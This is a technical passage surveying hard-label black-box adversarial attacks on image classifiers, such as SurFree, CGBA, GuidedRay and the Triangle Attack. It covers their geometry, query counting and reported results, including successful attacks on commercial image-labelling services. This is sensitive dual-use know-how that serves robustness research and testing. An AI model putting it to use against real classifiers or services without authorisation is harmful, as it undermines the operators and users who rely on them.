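SurFree and CGBA search along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the benign input x to the current boundary point. Every other point on the arc is closer to x than the boundary point is, so any misclassified point found further along it is an improvement. If the current distance is D, a point on the arc at an angle ψ to the diameter, measured at x, is D cos ψ from x. With D = 10 and a boundary crossing at 60 degrees, the new distance is 5.

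If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the arc crosses it at the point closest to x, because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle (Thales's theorem).

The line from x to the boundary point doesn't determine a plane, so the attack needs a second direction. SurFree tries random directions and uses no queries to estimate the normal vector. CGBA estimates the normal vector from noisy copies, as HopSkipJump does, and uses it as the second direction. It then queries the arc at 45 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on until it gets the correct label, and runs a binary search on the angle. The arc ends at x, where the label is correct, so CGBA always finds a boundary crossing. Like SurFree, the Triangle Attack searches in a plane without estimating the normal vector, but it uses a triangle instead of an arc.

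Targeted attacks need a different search. Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted examples. It was fairly flat in the untargeted examples but curved sharply around a narrow target region in the targeted ones. Their variant CGBA-H therefore starts with half the angle between the diameter and the normal vector, and keeps halving it until the classifier returns the target class. It then runs a binary search straight towards x. In targeted ResNet-50 tests, its median norm was 21.8 after 5,000 queries and 4.0 after 20,000, compared with 41.7 and 5.4 for CGBA.

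Whether estimating the normal vector helps depends on the query budget. In one comparison by Reza and colleagues, CGBA, which estimates the vector, and SurFree, which does not, drew random patterns from the same 84,672-dimensional space. SurFree had the smaller median perturbation after 1,000 queries (8.9 against 10.5), but CGBA had the smaller one after 2,500 (4.1 against 4.8).

### How much 200 labels reveal

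The cosine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one measures how good the estimate is. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles to the truth. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the expected squared cosine after q sign queries in d dimensions, for random test directions at right angles to one another:

expected cos² = (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d

Let n be the true direction, with length 1, and let c₁ to c_q be its components along the q test directions. Each query gives the sign of one component but not its size. The estimate is the sum of the test directions, each multiplied by its sign, divided by √q to give it length 1. Its cosine with n is then (|c₁| + … + |c_q|)/√q.

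Squaring this sum gives q terms of the form c², each with an expected value of 1/d, because the squares of all d components of n add up to 1. It also gives q(q − 1) products of two different components, each with an expected value of 2/(πd). Adding these expected values and dividing by q gives the formula.

The table shows the square root of the result for a full 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 dimensions, and for a space of 9,408 dimensions.

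| Sign queries | Typical cosine, 150,528 dimensions | Typical cosine, 9,408 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.260 |
| 5,000 | 0.145 | 0.582 |

With 200 queries on the full image, the estimate is more than 88 degrees away from the true direction. The cosine of this angle grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so doubling it takes about four times as many queries. Reducing the number of dimensions by a factor of 16 makes the cosine four times as large without more queries.

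Even a poor estimate of the boundary's normal vector can help shorten the perturbation. Suppose the boundary is flat and the current perturbation is 20 times as long as the shortest one, so its cosine with the normal vector is 0.05. If the estimate has cosine c with the normal vector, an arc search in the plane containing the perturbation and the estimate multiplies the perturbation's length by about 0.05/√(0.05² + c²). This shortens it by 14% when c = 0.029 and by 61% when c = 0.117.

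### Working in fewer dimensions

Many attacks therefore draw their random patterns from a smaller space, most often a low-frequency subspace. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine. Keeping only the 56 × 56 lowest-frequency patterns for each of the three colours leaves 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions. Random noise from this subspace looks like soft blotches instead of grain.

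The search loses the part of the true direction that lies outside the subspace. If the subspace contains a share s of the direction's squared length, the expected squared cosine is s times the formula's value for the smaller dimension. The 9,408-dimensional subspace has one sixteenth as many dimensions as the full space, so it improves the estimate only if s is more than 1/16. A random subspace would have an average s of 1/16, so it would not improve the estimate on average. Low frequencies help because they contain more than their proportional share of the directions that classifiers are sensitive to.

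With s = 0.5, for example, the cosine after 200 queries would be 0.082, almost three times the value for the full image. But no number of queries could raise it above √0.5, or about 0.71. A small subspace should therefore work well for small query budgets and less well for large ones.

Reza and colleagues tested CGBA with five sizes of subspace on 100 images, and their median ℓ2 norms fit this expectation:

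| Dimensions | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 4.09 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 3.06 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 2.42 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 2.35 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| About 1,000 | 4.81 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

The smallest subspace was close to the best at 1,000 queries but the worst of the five at 10,000. SurFree, which doesn't estimate a normal vector, gained little from reducing the dimension by any amount.

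In ARS-OPT, the subspace mattered more than the momentum. Xu and colleagues tested the attack with random vectors from the full space and from a 9,408-dimensional subspace. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the subspace reduced the mean norm from 9.3 to 3.9 on Inception-v4 and from 7.2 to 4.0 on Swin Transformer. With the subspace, ARS-OPT had the lowest mean norm of the attacks without surrogates on Swin Transformer, but QEBA did slightly better on Inception-v4, with 3.7.

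Some attacks reduce the dimensions in other ways. AHA generates its random patterns at a quarter of the image's width and height. QEBA has a similar spatial version as well as its low-frequency one. The blocks in RayS have a related effect, since flipping a whole block tests thousands of pixel values with one decision.

### A starting pattern from the image's own frequencies

Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack uses patterns of plus and minus signs, as RayS and ADBA do, but starts from a better pattern, which it builds without any queries. It cuts the benign image into small blocks, for example 8 × 8 pixels, and uses the DCT to split each block into frequencies. It then measures how much each frequency varies from block to block and adds random noise in proportion. After converting the result back to pixels, it keeps only whether each value went up (plus) or down (minus).

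The idea is that classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies where natural images vary most. The evidence is uneven. For the vision transformer ViT-B-32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness, and 0.88 and 0.93 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, the colour correlations were above 0.9, but the brightness correlation was only 0.03.

The pattern still gave a much closer starting point on ResNet-50. The median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for random noise or a random picture and 0.53 for RayS's starting point. With a threshold of 0.05, the attack has to reduce that median distance by only about 0.02.

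The search then flips signs in groups. RayS and ADBA divide the list of values into equal blocks, which cut across the patches in the starting pattern. Liu and colleagues instead keep each run of equal signs together. On ImageNet, this reduces about 150,000 separate values to 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size.

They also tested the start and the grouping separately. These are success rates on a vision transformer with 500 queries:

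| Start | ADBA's equal blocks | Groups that follow the starting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| All pluses | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Frequency pattern | 75.5% | 85.5% |

When the search used equal blocks, the frequency pattern did no better than all pluses at this budget. The improvement came from combining the pattern with the matching groups.

On ResNet-50, the advantage over ADBA was largest at small budgets. Success rates were 55% against ADBA's 22.5% with 50 queries, 75% against 71% with 200, and 97.5% against 93.5% with 1,000. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the rates with 1,000 queries were 48.5% and 45%, a difference within the margin of error for 200 images.

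These figures are for the version that chooses the block size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models. The results for 5 and 10 queries come from a version with a fixed block size. Liu and colleagues chose that size because it had the highest average success rate. A tester with a new model would first have to find a good block size on other images, and should count those queries too.

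They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, again using an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.05. The medians count successful attacks only.

| Service | Success, ADBA | Success, Liu and colleagues | Median queries, ADBA | Median queries, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 61 | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 26 | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 25 | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 25 | 21 |

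A few dozen queries were therefore enough for most images on all four services. The threshold is fairly loose because it allows every pixel value to change by almost 13 of the 255 brightness steps. A tester who needs changes that are less visible will probably need more queries.

### Finding a start for targeted attacks

For targeted attacks in the style of RayS, the hardest part can be finding any starting point. In targeted tests on ImageNet by Yuan and colleagues, RayS had no success within 5,000 queries. Even directions derived from a picture of the target class reach that class only about one time in ten on ImageNet.

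Their attack, GuidedRay, tests many such directions at one query each:

1. Take a picture of the target class and alter it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Compare it with the benign input and note for each pixel value whether it is higher or lower. This gives a list of pluses and minuses.
3. Move the benign input in that direction by the same ℓ2 distance as separates it from the altered picture, and query the result. If the label is the target class, start the RayS search from there. Otherwise return to step 1.

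The single query can miss a direction that works only at another distance, but a full search of each candidate would cost far more.

The random alterations matter because similar directions tend to fail together. Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions on CIFAR-10. The sets closest to the original picture's direction contained at least one working direction in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for the most varied sets. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, giving RayS a single direction from a target-class picture improved it only modestly.

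On all three image collections, GuidedRay had the highest success rate of the six attacks when given one picture of the target class and 5,000 queries. Bounce, an attack from 2024, had the second-highest success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Images | ℓ∞ threshold | GuidedRay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 30.4% | 26.1% (Bounce) |
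| ImageNet | 0.2 | 40.2% | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) |

The ImageNet threshold allows every value to change by 51 brightness steps, which people can usually see, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about changes they wouldn't notice.

Using more pictures of the target class improved results more than changing the attack did. With 30 pictures instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40% to 77% at 5,000 queries, and from 17% to 36% at 500. In untargeted tests on ImageNet, where any wrong label counts as success, GuidedRay and RayS differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

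## The Triangle Attack step by step

The Triangle Attack shortens a perturbation without estimating the decision boundary's normal vector. It picks a plane through the benign input and the current adversarial example, then tests a few points in that plane that are closer to the benign input. Trigonometry gives the size of each new perturbation in advance, so the tester needs only the classifier's label.

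### The triangle and the law of sines

Wang and colleagues observe that in any attack that works in steps, the benign input x, the current adversarial example and the next candidate form a triangle. The two sides that meet at x are the current perturbation, with length δ, and the candidate's perturbation, with length δ_next. The attack makes progress when δ_next is less than δ and the classifier still mislabels the candidate.

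Two angles fix the shape of the triangle. The angle at x, between the two perturbations, is β, and the angle at the candidate is α. The third angle, at the current adversarial example, is therefore π − α − β.

By the law of sines, dividing any side of a triangle by the sine of the opposite angle gives the same number. The side δ lies opposite α, and δ_next lies opposite π − α − β:

δ / sin α = δ_next / sin(π − α − β)

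Since sin(π − z) equals sin z, this gives:

δ_next = δ · sin(α + β) / sin α

The longer side of a triangle always lies opposite the larger angle. The perturbation therefore shrinks exactly when π − α − β is smaller than α, which means:

β + 2α > π

When the two sides of this condition are equal, the triangle is isosceles and the perturbation keeps its length.

When α is a right angle (π/2), the formula reduces to δ_next = δ cos β. A β of π/16 then shortens the perturbation by 1.9%, and a β of π/4 shortens it by 29%. The attack lets α vary by up to 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) from π/2 in either direction. The table shows how much the perturbation shrinks at the middle and both ends of that range.

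| β | α = 84.3° | α = 90° | α = 95.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/16 (11.25°) | none | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| π/8 (22.5°) | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| π/4 (45°) | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| 3π/8 (67.5°) | 52% | 62% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues write the size of a perturbation as a general ℓp norm, but their attack uses the law of sines, which holds only for Euclidean lengths. The attack therefore minimises the ℓ2 norm, or equivalently the RMSE, and is poorly suited to a test with an ℓ∞ threshold.

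### One plane at a time

In the steps below, a test succeeds if the classifier returns a wrong label.

1. Find a random perturbation that makes the classifier err, and use binary search to bring it close to the boundary. Set α to π/2.
2. Draw a random direction from the lowest 10% of DCT frequencies. Together with the current perturbation, it determines a plane through x.
3. Set β to π/16 or π − 2α, whichever is larger. Work out the third corner of the triangle, convert it from frequencies back to pixel values, and query it. If the test fails, query the mirror image on the other side of the line, at −β. If that fails too, drop the plane and return to step 2.
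4. If either test succeeds, look for a larger β. The upper limit is π/2 or π − α, whichever is smaller. Query the midpoint of the range, and its mirror image if the first test fails. After a success, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. After two failures, it becomes the new upper limit. Do this N times.
5. Make the best successful candidate the current adversarial example, and return to step 2.

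The attack also raises α after a successful test and lowers it after a failed one. It stops when the query budget runs out.

The angle β must not exceed π/2, because the candidate would then lie on the far side of x. The sum α + β must also stay below π, because at π the candidate would coincide with x, which the classifier labels correctly.

Suppose the current perturbation has length 40 and α is 90 degrees. In the chosen plane, the wrong labels on the positive side run up to β = 39 degrees, and there are none on the negative side. With N = 2, the attack proceeds as follows:

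| Query | β | Distance from x | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.25° | 39.2 | Wrong |
| 2 | +50.6° | 25.4 | Correct |
| 3 | −50.6° | 25.4 | Correct |
| 4 | +30.9° | 34.3 | Wrong |

Four queries have cut the perturbation from 40 to 34.3, or by 14%. The best point on this curve, at 39 degrees, would have cut it to about 31. More rounds of bisection would get closer to that point, but the attack uses those queries on a new plane. If α stays close to 90 degrees, two rounds in a plane that the attack keeps can only cut the perturbation by about 2%, 14%, 37% or 66%.

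Each step also changes what the perturbation looks like. Let u be the direction of the current perturbation and v the part of the new direction at right angles to it, both with length 1. At α = 90 degrees, the new perturbation is:

δ cos β · (u cos β + v sin β)

At β = 30.9 degrees, the step keeps 74% of the old perturbation and adds a smooth pattern of length 0.44δ. If the attack starts from grainy noise, broad blotches replace the grain over successive steps.

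The pseudo-code compares each label with the label of x, so the attack as described is untargeted. A tester could make it targeted by counting only the target class as a success. However, Reza and colleagues found sharply curved boundaries around narrow target regions, so two tests at a fixed small angle would probably miss the target class often.

### The settings, and two that need checking

Wang and colleagues list these settings in their slides and in the paper:

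| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Rounds of bisection in each plane | 2 |
| d | "Dimension" of the sampled line | 3 |
| γ | Rise in α after a success | 0.01 radians (0.57°) |
| λ | Fall in α after a failure, as a share of γ | 0.05 |
| τ | Largest departure of α from 90° | 0.1 radians (5.7°) |
| Smallest β | Angle of the opening test | π/16 (11.25°) |
| Frequency share | Where the random directions come from | Lowest 10% |

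The meaning of d is unclear, because a line has only one dimension. The most natural reading is that d is the number of wave patterns in the random direction. With d = 3, the attack would mix three smooth patterns and leave every other frequency unchanged. An early version of the paper used d = 1. In the supplement to the conference version, Wang and colleagues explain that a small d gives more varied planes. They report that success falls as d rises from 1 to 10, yet they use d = 3.

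The "lowest 10%" also has two possible meanings. It could mean a tenth of all the DCT coefficients, which is about 15,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If it instead means a tenth of the width and height, the block of frequencies has 22 × 22 coefficients for each colour, or 1,452 in total, which is about 1% of all coefficients. A tester who reimplements the attack should check both settings against the original code, since they determine which directions the attack can try.

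### Counting the queries

The attack uses two queries on a plane that it drops. A plane that it keeps takes one or two queries for the opening test and one or two for each round of bisection, for a total of three to six when N = 2.

Wang and colleagues print pseudo-code that doesn't count all of these. It adds one to the counter when an opening test fails, but adds nothing when an opening test succeeds. The count is therefore one too low for every plane that the attack keeps:

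| What happens in the plane | Queries sent | Queries counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both opening tests fail | 2 | 2 |
| Every test on the positive side succeeds | 3 | 2 |
| The worked example above | 4 | 3 |
| Every test on the positive side fails | 6 | 5 |

If the attack kept one plane in five, at four queries each, a counted budget of 1,000 would correspond to about 1,090 real queries. If it kept half of them, the real number would be 1,200. The loop is also ambiguous. Taken literally, "for i = 0 → N" means three rounds when N is 2, and up to eight queries in a plane.

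The pseudo-code also sets the counter to zero after finding the starting point, so the count leaves out the queries used in the binary search. The paper's example images against Tencent's service are consistent with this, as they show adversarial examples at "0 queries" that already have an RMSE of 0.071 to 0.139. Leaving out ten or twenty queries hardly matters with a budget of 1,000, but they would be a large part of a budget of 50.

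Wang and colleagues released their program with their 200 test images, and it reports success rates at RMSE thresholds of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The program may count queries differently from the pseudo-code. A tester can count them independently by wrapping the target model in a short function that adds one at every call, including those made while finding the starting point. The same function can enforce the query budget and save each label.

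The last step of the pseudo-code can also cause problems in a reimplementation. It builds the next adversarial example from the latest values of α and β, but α has changed since the last test, so the image differs slightly from the one the classifier labelled. The formula also doesn't record whether the success was at β or −β. Saving the image that was queried avoids both problems.

### How α moves

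For a given β, all candidates lie on one ray from x, and α sets how far out along the ray the candidate is. A larger α puts it closer to x. Wang and colleagues state the trade-off as a proposition: a smaller α makes an adversarial example easier to find, while a larger α gives a smaller perturbation. No single value suits every image and model, so they adjust α as the attack runs:

- after a success, α rises by γ, up to a limit of π/2 + τ
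- after a failure, α falls by λγ, down to a limit of π/2 − τ

With their settings, a success adds 0.01 radians and a failure subtracts 0.0005, so one success outweighs 20 failures. Wang and colleagues made the downward step small because failures are much more common than successes. If a share p of tests succeeds, α rises on average when:

0.01p > 0.0005(1 − p)

This holds when p is more than 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 30% of tests succeed, α rises by 0.00265 per test on average, and it takes about 38 tests to go from 90 degrees to the upper limit. At a 10% success rate it takes about 180. (In the pseudo-code, an opening test that succeeds doesn't change α, so the real climb would be slower.)

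As long as successes are fairly common, α should therefore spend much of a 1,000-query attack near 95.7 degrees. It falls slowly, taking 400 failures in a row to go from the upper limit to the lower one. In practice, the rule works more like a gradual switch from cautious to bolder steps than a fine adjustment for each plane.

That switch matters most for the first test. With α at its upper limit, a success at β = 11.25 degrees shortens the perturbation by 3.9% instead of 1.9%. With α at its lower limit, the condition β + 2α > π requires β to be above 0.2 radians, slightly more than π/16. The attack then starts at exactly 0.2 radians, where the candidate is as far from x as the current adversarial example. A success there changes the perturbation's direction but shortens it only if a round of bisection also succeeds.

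### The same semicircle as SurFree

If α is 90 degrees, the triangle has a right angle at the candidate, so by the converse of Thales's theorem the candidate lies on the semicircle that SurFree searches between x and the current adversarial example.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) shows why this semicircle suits a flat boundary. Of all the points at a given distance from x, the one on the semicircle is the most likely to get a wrong label. The paper also shows that if a point on the semicircle gets a wrong label, so does every point between it and the current adversarial example. Bisection is therefore safe on a flat boundary, because a failure at one angle rules out all larger angles on that side.

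Changing α moves the candidates to a different circular arc through the same two points. An α above 90 degrees gives a shallower arc inside the semicircle, and an α below 90 degrees gives an arc that bulges outside it. The arc's greatest distance from the line is 0.5δ for the semicircle, 0.45δ at the largest allowed α and 0.55δ at the smallest. The Triangle Attack therefore searches a slightly adjustable version of SurFree's curve.

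The two attacks differ more in how they use their queries. With its published settings, SurFree tries angles of 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees in that order, stopping at the first success. A useless direction therefore takes six queries, against two for the Triangle Attack. After a success, SurFree refines the angle until the new point is close to the boundary. The Triangle Attack stops after N rounds and starts the next plane from its current point, which is usually some way inside the region of wrong labels.

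That leftover distance makes the next opening test easier. In the worked example, the perturbation went from 40 to 34.3. If the boundary is flat and at distance 10 from x, as in the next part of this section, the new adversarial example is about 0.9 beyond the boundary, measured at right angles to it. The next opening test would then succeed even if the random direction ran parallel to the boundary, so the attack would still gain 1.9%. Returning to the boundary would remove all the leftover distance at once but take several queries. Wang and colleagues tested both options and found that skipping the return worked better.

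Wang and colleagues also present searching in frequency space as a difference from SurFree, which draws its directions there but moves the image in pixel space. In principle this should matter little. If the DCT has the standard orthonormal scaling, it preserves lengths and angles, so the same triangle gives the same image in either space. They measured a benefit, but it probably comes from details such as the choice of directions, the scaling of the transform or the treatment of pixel values outside the valid range.

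SurFree and the Triangle Attack choose directions differently. SurFree gives every low-frequency coefficient a random value of −1, 0 or 1 and scales it by the strength of that frequency in the benign image. It also makes each new direction perpendicular to up to 100 earlier ones. The Triangle Attack draws each direction without regard to earlier ones, apparently from only a few patterns.

### Why the gains should slow down

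A simple model shows when a plane is worth keeping. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance h from x, and the current adversarial example is exactly on it. Let n be the boundary's unit normal vector, and let the current perturbation have direction u and length δ. Then n·u = h/δ measures how directly the perturbation points at the boundary. It is small when the perturbation is much too long and approaches 1 as the attack nears the shortest perturbation.

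With α at 90 degrees, the candidate gets a wrong label if it is at least as far from x in the direction n as the boundary is:

δ cos β · (cos β · n·u + sin β · n·v) ≥ δ · n·u

Dividing by δ, moving the first term to the right and using 1 − cos²β = sin²β gives:

n·v ≥ tan β · n·u

The test at −β succeeds if n·v is at least as far below zero. Maho and colleagues derive the same condition, using polar coordinates.

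For the opening test, tan β is 0.199. If the boundary is at distance 10 and the perturbation has length 40, n·u is 0.25 and the random direction needs an n·v of 0.05. When the perturbation has shrunk to 11, n·u is 0.91 and the direction needs an n·v of 0.18. Only the ratio of the two distances matters, so the same figures apply to a boundary at distance 1 and perturbations of length 4 and 1.1.

Good directions also become rarer. The current perturbation already accounts for part of n, and the new direction is at right angles to it, so n·v can't exceed √(1 − (n·u)²). This limit is 0.97 when the perturbation is 40 and only 0.42 when it is 11. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) includes an exact formula for the average size of n·v when v is random in m dimensions. For large m, it is close to:

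√(2 / (π(m − 1))) · √(1 − (n·u)²)

The table applies this to a subspace of 1,452 dimensions, the smaller reading of "lowest 10%". It assumes the subspace contains all of n, the best case for the attacker. The last column is the chance that at least one of the two opening tests succeeds.

| Perturbation length | n·u | n·v needed | Average size of n·v | Chance of keeping the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
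| 200 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 45% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.018 | 0.001% |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.009 | Practically zero |

The model therefore predicts fast gains at first and then a stall. When the perturbation is ten times the shortest possible length, nearly half of the planes are useful. At four times the shortest possible length, the attack discards about 19 planes for each one it keeps, which takes 38 queries. In a subspace of 15,000 dimensions, the stall would come earlier.

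The real attack may do better than this, because its directions are probably not spread evenly over the subspace. If each direction contains only a few wave patterns, its n·v depends on how sensitive the classifier is to those patterns. If one pattern has a component of 0.2 along n, a direction made of that pattern alone could succeed even at length 11, where an evenly spread direction almost never would. This could be why small values of d worked better. Curved boundaries and starting points beyond the boundary also affect the chance of success.

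A larger α makes the opening test harder to pass. At 90 degrees, n·v must be at least 0.199 times n·u, and the step cuts the perturbation by 1.9%. At 95.7 degrees, the threshold rises to 0.305 and the cut to 3.9%. Staying on the semicircle, where α is 90 degrees, and raising β to 16 degrees gives the same 3.9% cut with a threshold of only 0.287. On a flat boundary, raising α is therefore a slightly worse way to take a bigger step than raising β.

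The fixed minimum for β probably contributes more to the stall. SurFree reduces its angles after failures, so it can keep taking smaller steps. At length 11, a step of 1 degree needs an n·v of only 0.016, although it shortens the perturbation by 0.015%. The Triangle Attack never tries a β below 11.25 degrees, so it drops planes that could still give a small improvement. A tester with a large budget could try lowering this minimum as the attack goes on.

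The limited evidence on how quickly the perturbation shrinks fits the model. In one of the three examples against Tencent's service, the perturbation's RMSE fell from 0.071 to 0.029 after 50 queries, 0.017 after 100 and 0.007 after 200. The first 50 queries removed 59% of the perturbation, and the next 50 removed 41% of what remained. Progress slowed in the other two examples as well. Wang and colleagues selected these examples, so they are weak evidence about typical images. Reza and colleagues' curves for untargeted attacks are better evidence. They show the Triangle Attack losing its early lead over SurFree, as one would expect if the Triangle Attack drops planes after few queries and SurFree can keep taking smaller steps.

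### An objection to the α rule

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, dispute the claim that a smaller α makes success easier. A smaller α moves the candidate outwards along a ray from x. This helps if every point on the ray beyond the boundary is misclassified, as with a flat boundary. But a curved boundary can cross the ray several times, so a point further out may be classified correctly again.

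Meng and colleagues draw two such cases. In the first, the candidate gets a wrong label, so α rises. The next candidate gets the correct label, so α falls again, and the attack ends up near its first success without testing a better adversarial example. In the second, the candidate gets the correct label and α falls, but the images that would get wrong labels are closer to x. The attack would have to raise α to reach them, but its rule keeps lowering α. They conclude that the attack could use up all its queries in this way and fail.

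The objection to the proposition is right, since whether the proposition holds depends on the shape of the boundary. This flaw probably harms the attack less than the drawings suggest. The attack drops a plane after two failed opening tests and draws a new one, so the second case would have to occur in plane after plane to exhaust the budget. Even then, the attack would still have the adversarial example it started from. The range of α is also narrow. At β = 50.6 degrees, changing α from one limit to the other moves the candidate only from 0.71δ to 0.56δ, so no rule for α with the same limits can reach a pocket of wrong labels outside that stretch.

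Meng and colleagues replace the rule with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. They call the result TARL. The table has a row for each possible value of α and a column for each action, which is to raise or lower α. All entries start at zero. After each query, the attack updates the entry for the action it took:

new value = old value + η · (reward + κ · best value in the next row − old value)

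Here η is the learning rate, and κ sets how much later rewards count. The attack usually takes the action with the higher value in the current row, but with a small probability it takes a fixed default action. Unlike the original rule, it can therefore raise α after a failure, which is the right move in the second drawing. The choice of planes and the bisection of β stay the same. Bisection relies on a similar assumption, that if one angle fails, larger ones will too, so the attack can still go wrong when the boundary has several crossings.

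The published description of TARL gives two different rewards. In the text, a success earns 1 divided by the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and a failure earns zero. A perturbation of length 20 earns 0.05, and one of length 10 earns 0.1. In the pseudo-code, a success earns minus the ℓ2 norm, so these perturbations would earn −20 and −10, while a failure still earns zero. With that reward, the table would favour actions that lead to failure. The version in the text makes sense, and anyone implementing TARL should use it.

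Even with the sensible reward, the table's limited information severely limits learning. It records α but not β, the plane or the current length of the perturbation, although all three affect whether a test succeeds. As the perturbation shrinks during the attack, successes receive larger rewards whatever α is, so the same action looks better when taken late than when taken early. The best α may also differ between planes. Meng and colleagues report success rates close to the original attack's with half as many queries, but that result alone doesn't show that the table captures the shape of the boundary.

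## What tests of the Triangle Attack show

In the paper that introduced it, the Triangle Attack beat nearly all its rivals when each attack was allowed 1,000 queries per image. It came last in a test by other researchers that allowed 10,000 queries on ImageNet networks.

### The original test

Wang and colleagues attacked five convolutional networks, using 200 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly. For comparison, they ran seven other attacks, using the same method to find a starting point and the settings from each attack's own paper.

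SurFree and GeoDA were the strongest competing attacks. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the Triangle Attack (TA) and SurFree at three RMSE thresholds (ℓ2 norms of about 38.8, 19.4 and 3.9 at 224 × 224 pixels).

| Network | TA, 0.1 | SurFree, 0.1 | TA, 0.05 | SurFree, 0.05 | TA, 0.01 | SurFree, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100 | 99.5 | 95 | 92.5 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
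| Inception-v3 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 67.5 | 30 | 24.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 98.5 | 94 | 87 | 51.5 | 36 |
| ResNet-101 | 99 | 95.5 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 40 | 27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.5 | 97 | 92.5 | 78 | 43.5 | 29 |

At the loosest threshold, both attacks succeed on almost every picture for all models except Inception-v3, so those results are little help in ranking them. GeoDA led by one picture on DenseNet-121 at that threshold, with a 100% success rate. At a threshold of 0.01, the Triangle Attack's lead over SurFree ranges from 5 percentage points on VGG-16 to 15.5 on ResNet-18.

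With 200 pictures per attack, a gap between two rates near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, if the two sets of results are independent. By that standard, the leads at 0.01 on ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 are probably real, while those on VGG-16 and Inception-v3 could be due to chance. Both attacks ran on the same pictures, so a picture-by-picture comparison might confirm smaller gaps, but the paper gives only totals.

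In a supplement, Wang and colleagues repeated the VGG-16 comparison with 1,000 images. The lead at 0.01 shrank from 5 points to 3.2 (39.7% against 36.5%), still within the margin of about 4 points for that sample. At 0.05 the lead was 3.7 points (93.9% against 90.2%) and the margin only 2.4, so the larger sample supports a small advantage at that threshold. They attribute the small samples usual in this field to the computation required. The papers on QEBA, HopSkipJump and GeoDA used 50, 100 and 350 images, respectively.

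### Twenty pictures on a commercial service

Wang and colleagues also attacked Tencent's image-labelling service, using only 20 pictures because of the price. The table shows how many of the 20 each attack had successfully altered after 200, 500 and 1,000 queries.

| Attack | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | 15 / 17 / 17 | 8 / 12 / 13 |
| GeoDA | 13 / 14 / 14 | 3 / 7 / 12 |
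| SurFree | 12 / 12 / 13 | 5 / 8 / 10 |
| QEBA | 11 / 11 / 12 | 3 / 8 / 9 |
| HopSkipJump | 6 / 6 / 8 | 2 / 5 / 6 |
| Sign-OPT | 4 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| OPT | 1 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

Twenty pictures are enough to show that the service was vulnerable and that the Triangle Attack did better than OPT at this budget, but too few to rank the leading attacks. A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 95%. The Triangle Attack's lead over GeoDA at 0.05 is three pictures. Even if those were the only three on which the attacks differed, two equally good attacks would have all three go to one or the other a quarter of the time.

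Wang and colleagues write that their attack succeeded on more pictures with 500 queries than the best rival did with 1,000. That is true at 0.05, where their attack succeeded on 17 pictures and the rival on 14, but at 0.01 both succeeded on 12.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of the attack matter, Wang and colleagues ran altered versions of it on ResNet-18, again with 1,000 queries. The biggest effect came from the space in which the attack builds its triangles:

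| Version | RMSE 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles in pixel space | 39.5% | 17.5% | 3% |
| Directions from frequency space, triangles in pixel space | 97.5% | 73% | 22.5% |
| Triangles in frequency space, all frequencies | 98.5% | 85% | 25.5% |
| Triangles in frequency space, lowest 10% | 100% | 94% | 51.5% |

In pixel space, the triangle search did worse than OPT, the weakest of the seven rival attacks on this network. OPT succeeded on 67%, 36% and 6% of pictures. The triangle geometry alone therefore doesn't make the attack efficient, because it needs good directions. Restricting them to low frequencies doubled the success rate at the strictest threshold.

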